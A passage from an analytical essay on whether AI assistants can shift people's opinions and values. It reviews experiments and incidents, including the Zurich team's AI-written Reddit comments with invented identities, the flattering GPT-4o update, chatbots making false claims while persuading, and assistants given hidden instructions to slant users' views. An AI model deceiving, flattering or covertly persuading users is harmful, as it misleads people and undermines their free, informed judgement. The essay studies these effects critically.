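The European Union has gone further, though its laws target manipulation, not experiments. Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has barred online platforms in general from designing their sites in ways that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which resembles the switch that Zittrain wanted from information fiduciaries. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Far Did They Go?* that the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use purposefully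 manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions. That ban took effect in February 2025, but it applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. A company that moved each user's opinions very slightly could argue that it had harmed nobody significantly, so the dispute about small effects arises under this law too.

Neither law requires a platform to ask its users before testing one version of a feed against another. They could stop an experiment like the one in 2012 only if it counted as manipulation.

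### AI-written comments on Reddit

The closest later case involved university researchers instead of a company. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posed as ordinary members and posted replies written by AI models. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported more than 1,700 of these comments.

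Jaidka and Ahmed describe how the system worked:

1. For some replies, a separate AI model read the past posts of the person who had started the discussion, and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.
2. AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 16 possible replies.
3. Another model compared the replies with each other and picked a winner.
4. The system posted the winner after a random delay.

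The researchers said they had also read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, but they did not stop the AI from inventing a life story. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In 43% of the 1,532 comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed, the AI claimed some identity in the first person, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience, which a language model could not have had. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers also falsely told the profiling model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

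This time an ethics committee at the university had seen the plan in advance. In April 2024 it called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers plainly ignored the last part, since the forum banned AI-written comments. The university told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September, before the experiment began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers.

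The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished the experiment. According to the AI Incident Database, the two sides argued for more than a month before the moderators told members on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. It also reports that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal and refused to block publication. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

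Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish and apologized more fully. The university promised stricter reviews and more consultation with online communities.

Meyer's defence of Facebook does little to justify the Zurich experiment. No company was planning to fill the forum with fake trauma counsellors, so the experiment did not compare two policies that anybody would accept. The researchers could answer that propagandists may already be doing this in secret, and that the public needs to know how well it works. That is a serious reason to study the subject, but others have studied it without deceiving the forum's members. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

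The experiment also did harm that asking each participant would not have prevented. Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab argued that the forum depends on members believing they are talking to people, and asked whether they still would. An ethics board that considers only the risk to each participant will miss this harm, as the San Diego board missed the risk to an election. Walsh recommended in 2019 that boards also consider effects on society.

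A newer experiment shows that researchers can study covert persuasion with consent. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) told participants at the start how long the study would last and that they might encounter persuasive information. Software alerted the researchers to any sensitive or unsafe conversation so they could step in. Review offices at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review. Volunteers who expect some persuasion may be more guarded than forum members who expect none, so the method isn't a perfect substitute. But the experiment weakens the Zurich researchers' claim that they had to deceive people who had never agreed to take part.

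## Do the results carry over to AI assistants?

The Facebook and search experiments are a weak basis for predicting how AI assistants will influence people, and researchers have now begun to test assistants directly. A chatbot instructed to argue for a candidate or a policy can shift people's opinions by several percentage points in a few minutes. Eight weeks of everyday conversations into which a chatbot slipped its arguments had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive chat. Neither result is about values, and the few experiments that come closer are small or short.

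### How an assistant differs from a feed or a ranking

Facebook's reminder to vote appeared for one day, and users could only click on it or ignore it. An assistant can talk to the same person every day and answer their objections. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes it more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues compared AI conversations with single messages written by an AI. Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither conversation nor tailoring the message to the reader was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), and concluded that long conversations with a lot of information are the most persuasive.

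An assistant writes the answer itself, whereas a feed or a ranking arranges what other people wrote. Someone who distrusts the first search result can open the second, but an assistant's answer does not list the points it left out. David Rand, a senior author of the Hackenburg study, warns on AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

On the other hand, outsiders can ask an assistant the same question every day and see whether the answer changes, which provides part of the baseline that Zittrain found missing from feeds. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024. The answers drifted slowly and sometimes jumped, and the changes were often mild but lasting. Some coincided with announced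 updates, and others had no known explanation. The models also answered differently when a question mentioned the user's party or ethnicity, so an auditor with a blank account may not get the same answers as a particular user.

As with a feed, one change to an assistant can reach everyone who uses it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because a trial with a small share of users had gone well.

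Meyer and Chabris had defended Facebook by arguing that companies should test changes on some users before imposing them on all. OpenAI did test its new model on some users first, but it measured whether they liked the model, not how it affected them. Flattery may well affect people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts with others. Nobody appears to have measured how those few days in April affected ChatGPT's users, so the episode is good evidence that a change to an assistant can reach many people, but it doesn't show whether the change had a lasting influence on them.

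A few weeks later, in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. This change was cruder and easier to spot, and users noticed it at once because the subject had nothing to do with their questions.

Users could also switch assistants fairly easily, since several companies offer good ones, whereas Epstein and Robertson worried about a search engine without rivals. But the rivals may not offer a different view. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues and found that the models mostly leaned the same way. On a subset of 20 issues, all of them were closer to Democratic voters' opinions than to Republican voters'. Competition therefore protects users better against one company's deliberate slant, which rivals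 have no reason to copy, than against a slant that all the companies produce by training their models in similar ways.

Suspicion also offers some protection against persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and it was less successful with people who had reason to think it was politically biased.

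### Chatbots with orders to persuade

In the best-known experiments, chatbots argued for an assigned side. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates, and then rated their preference again. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

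A 3.9-point shift on such a scale does not mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. Participants who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding gap for Trump was 2.2 points. Each figure compares two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so the effect of either one alone would be smaller. The gaps in Canada and Poland were between 6 and 10 points.

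These effects are large compared with those of campaign advertising, but it is less clear that they last. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that roughly a third of the American effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues got that figure by relating each person's change of opinion at the follow-up to their change right after the conversation, which gave a ratio of 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44).

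This calculation does not compare the randomly assigned groups, so a person who reconsidered only because they spent eight minutes thinking about the election would count as evidence that the chatbot's effect had lasted. Lin and colleagues think such cases are rare, and they note that a direct comparison between groups is much less likely to detect a faded effect. In that comparison, the remaining effect on candidate preference was about a quarter of the original and could not be distinguished from zero. When asked how they would vote, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one (interval from 0.4 to 5.5), but the two groups did not differ detectably in how likely they were to choose Trump. Some of the influence probably lasted a month, but the figure of a third is a rough guess.

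Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. According to Vargiu and Nai, each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Extra training in persuasion mattered more, making some models up to 50% more effective. When Hackenburg's team combined every technique that worked, they estimated an average shift of 16 points, and 26 among people who initially disagreed.

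Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the most persuasive chatbots "simply dole out the most information". They also made the most false claims. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, telling the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre to avoid facts and evidence reduced its effect on votes for him by about 70%. The same instruction made no clear difference to the chatbot supporting Mark Carney.

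If the chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them information, these experiments provide little evidence about whether AI can change people's values. A voter who wants cheaper health care may switch candidates after hearing that the other one would provide it, without any change in values. If the claim is false, the chatbot has misled the voter, but it has still appealed to values the voter already had.

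The experiments also don't show how often such conversations would happen outside a study. Researchers paid people to discuss politics with chatbots instructed to persuade them. In Lin's experiments the participants knew the chatbots' purpose, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. This may have put some of them on their guard, so a chatbot that hid its purpose might be more persuasive. But real users can change the subject or close the window. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary that accompanied the Hackenburg paper, calls the models persuasive "although not extraordinarily" so.

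### Influence that users didn't ask for

The main fear about value shaping is that people who want something else from an assistant, such as a fact or help with a letter, will get an opinion along with it. Epstein turned from rankings to this question in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which used an imitation of Amazon's Alexa called Dyslexa. Americans who knew almost nothing about the 2019 Australian election chose questions from a list, and Dyslexa answered aloud in favour of either Scott Morrison or Bill Shorten. VMP was 43.8% after one answer and 65.8% after six. VMP exaggerates the effect, as it did for search rankings, but if participants began evenly split, one spoken answer still moved about 22% of them.

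One group heard answers saying that Morrison wanted closer relations with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. The other group heard the same answers with the names swapped, so one group must have heard something false. An American with no other information would sensibly prefer the candidate who seemed friendlier to America. Epstein and colleagues left out abortion because participants' own views on it might have pushed them towards or away from a candidate. The experiment therefore relied on participants' values staying the same. It shows how easily a trusted source can mislead people who know nothing else about a subject.

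Noticing the bias protected people in one version of the experiment but not in another. Among those who heard four slanted answers, VMP was 22% for people who noticed the bias and 75% for the rest. Among those who heard six, the figures were 63% and 67%. Epstein and colleagues estimate that biased answers could shift more than 2.9 million votes in a US national election. They calculated this by applying the full laboratory effect from a related experiment with written answers to 15 million undecided voters. All of those voters would have to rely on such answers, and the answers would all have to favour the same candidate.

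Writing assistants are a more realistic case, because people already accept their suggestions routinely. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

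Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, published as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026). The topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, which are closer to moral values than a choice between Australian politicians. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, even when they rejected its suggestions. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Warning people about the bias before or after the writing task did not help, whereas warnings partly worked for search rankings.

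*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for this. Writers in the study accepted only suggestions they agreed with, so each decision felt like their own, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they considered. Search rankings seem to work similarly, by affecting what people read. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the Williams-Ceci study, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But the researchers had told their assistants to take a side, and participants gave their opinions right after writing.

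*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes the experiment closest to ordinary use, which Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran in the summer of 2026. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and memory of users' preferences, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The topic was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. They chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs or money.

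For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the unaltered assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
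|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on an imaginary yes-or-no ballot (points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Part of the difference arose because the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations in the hidden-argument group, and after five weeks two-thirds of that group had not come across it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% still never encountered it.

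But this explains only a small part of the difference. Among people whom the arguments did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of that of the open chat. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing mention is probably a much weaker argument. The sentences about basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

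In a smaller test on the same platform, during the preparatory month, the researchers made sure the topic came up by paying participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had secret instructions to praise social media to some people and give others a balanced view. The praise moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. This randomized comparison is better evidence of persistence than Lin and colleagues' figure of one-third. The result also means that a hidden slant can work when users raise the subject themselves.

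Conversations with AI assistants are not often about politics. According to Anthropic figures quoted in the eight-week study, elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%. At that rate, a person who has ten conversations a week would discuss one of those subjects about every 12 days. Values also come up when people ask how to treat a colleague or a parent, and a count of political conversations may miss those conversations.

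Participants in the hidden-argument group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and slightly more eager to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it as much as everyone else during the study. A company that used hidden arguments would risk losing customers to its rivals.

A determined company could also do more than these researchers did. They changed only the assistant's instructions, gave it no extra training in persuasion, and deliberately kept it restrained. The assistant was not a commercial product, and they tested it on one issue, with volunteers who knew they might encounter persuasion. No AI company appears to have published a comparable experiment on its own users, so outsiders rely on imitations of commercial assistants, as they do with search engines.

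### Would repetition reach people's values?

The newer experiments, like the older ones, mostly measured something other than values, usually opinions about candidates and policies. Sceptics can therefore accept every one of these results and still say that they have nothing to do with value shaping. If an assistant had changed someone's values, the change should show up on questions the person had never discussed with it, and should last after the person stopped using it. This is a strong objection, and very few experiments have tried to answer it.

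Teng and colleagues came closer than most. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with one that avoided moral questions. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later.

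The design has a weakness because the chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, whatever happens in between, which would move the ratings in the same directions as the chatbot's arguments. The scenarios discussed with the neutral chatbot don't rule this out, because their first ratings averaged near the middle of the scale, so falls from high ratings and rises from low ones would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. Even so, their direct comparison of the two chatbots at two weeks was only just significant (P = 0.04), after they had removed two outliers.

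The new judgements also did not spread much. Two weeks later, people showed no overall difference in how severely they wanted to punish the same acts. Someone who now thinks slightly better of one nepotistic manager but would punish the manager just as severely has hardly acquired a new value.

Could many such nudges add up to one? Suppose each exposure moves someone by e, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next exposure. With endless repetition, the total approaches

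e ÷ (1 − r).

If a chatbot moved a voter 3.9 points every month and a third of the accumulated shift lasted to the next month, the total would level off at about 5.9 points. If nine-tenths lasted, it would level off at 39 points. How much of the shift lasts matters far more than how often a company can repeat the conversation. Both totals assume that every conversation is equally persuasive.

That assumption looks doubtful. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* tested repetition with Trump and Clinton, whom participants knew well. VMP was 14.3%, 20.2% and 22.6% after one, two and three slanted searches, so each search added less than half as much as the one before. With an imitation of Alexa, VMP rose from 72.1% to 91.2% to 98.6%, but it cannot exceed 100% if a group starts out evenly split, so it had little room left to grow. Weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no sign that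 the effect was building up. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the experiment ended to see whether the effects lasted, but dropped it because the first result was so small.

Repetition does seem to affect some judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* had people judge whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them a biased AI's answer. Over 300 rounds, they changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased. A snap judgement about faces is very different from a value, but these people absorbed the AI's bias instead of merely deferring to it.

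Repetition can also change how people see the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Over that time, people changed their ratings of how competent and useful the chatbot was and how close they felt to it. These changes depended more on repeated use than on whether the chatbot knew anything about them. Seeking advice from an AI also affected how willing people said they were to seek it from other humans. If people come to rely on one adviser and consult fewer others, its later advice could influence them more. But in the eight-week experiment, hidden arguments did not work significantly better on people who trusted the assistant.

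Five days, two weeks and eight weeks are short periods for studying values, which usually shift over years. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found on their values questionnaire did not last even that long. The best evidence that a medium can shift a population's general outlook is still the study of Fox News, which drew on years of elections and compared towns that had the channel with towns that happened to get it late. AI assistants reached most of their users at almost the same time, so researchers may never be able to make a similar comparison.

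### A cautious estimate

The eight-week experiment allows a rough estimate of how a hidden slant could affect opinion on one policy. Suppose 10 million voters use an assistant, and its owner secretly instructs it to favour one side of a ballot question, then withdraws the instruction a month before the vote.

| Step | Figure | Why it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Users who don't already favour that side | half | An assumption, which varies by issue |
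| Share of them who encounter the argument | one-third | From the first five weeks of the experiment, in which people were paid to chat and the topic was unusually easy to raise |
| Shift among people it reaches | 2 points | The measured 1-point shift, adjusted for people the argument never reached; it could be zero |
| Share of the shift left after a month | one-third | From Lin and colleagues, whose method was indirect and whose chatbots argued openly |

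Multiplying these gives

10,000,000 × 0.5 × ⅓ × 0.02 × ⅓ ≈ 11,000 people,

or about one user in 900. The uncertainty in the measured shift alone stretches this from 17,000 people moving the wrong way to 40,000 moving the right way. If the company kept going until the day of the vote, so that nothing faded, the estimate would be 33,000. Opinions on a famous candidate would presumably be harder to move than opinions on basic income, and the sum leaves out anyone arguing the other side, as well as the chance that an auditor or a journalist would catch the company.

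An estimate based on the open conversation instead, assuming that every user on the other side had one, would be 10,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.21, or just over a million people. That is nearly a hundred times the earlier estimate, from the same experiment. Most of the difference comes from assuming that people will sit through an argument they didn't ask for and remember it on election day.

Even 11,000 votes could decide a very close ballot, but they would be votes on a single policy. The estimate can't be converted into one about values, because no experiment has yet measured a lasting shift in values that could be used for the third row.
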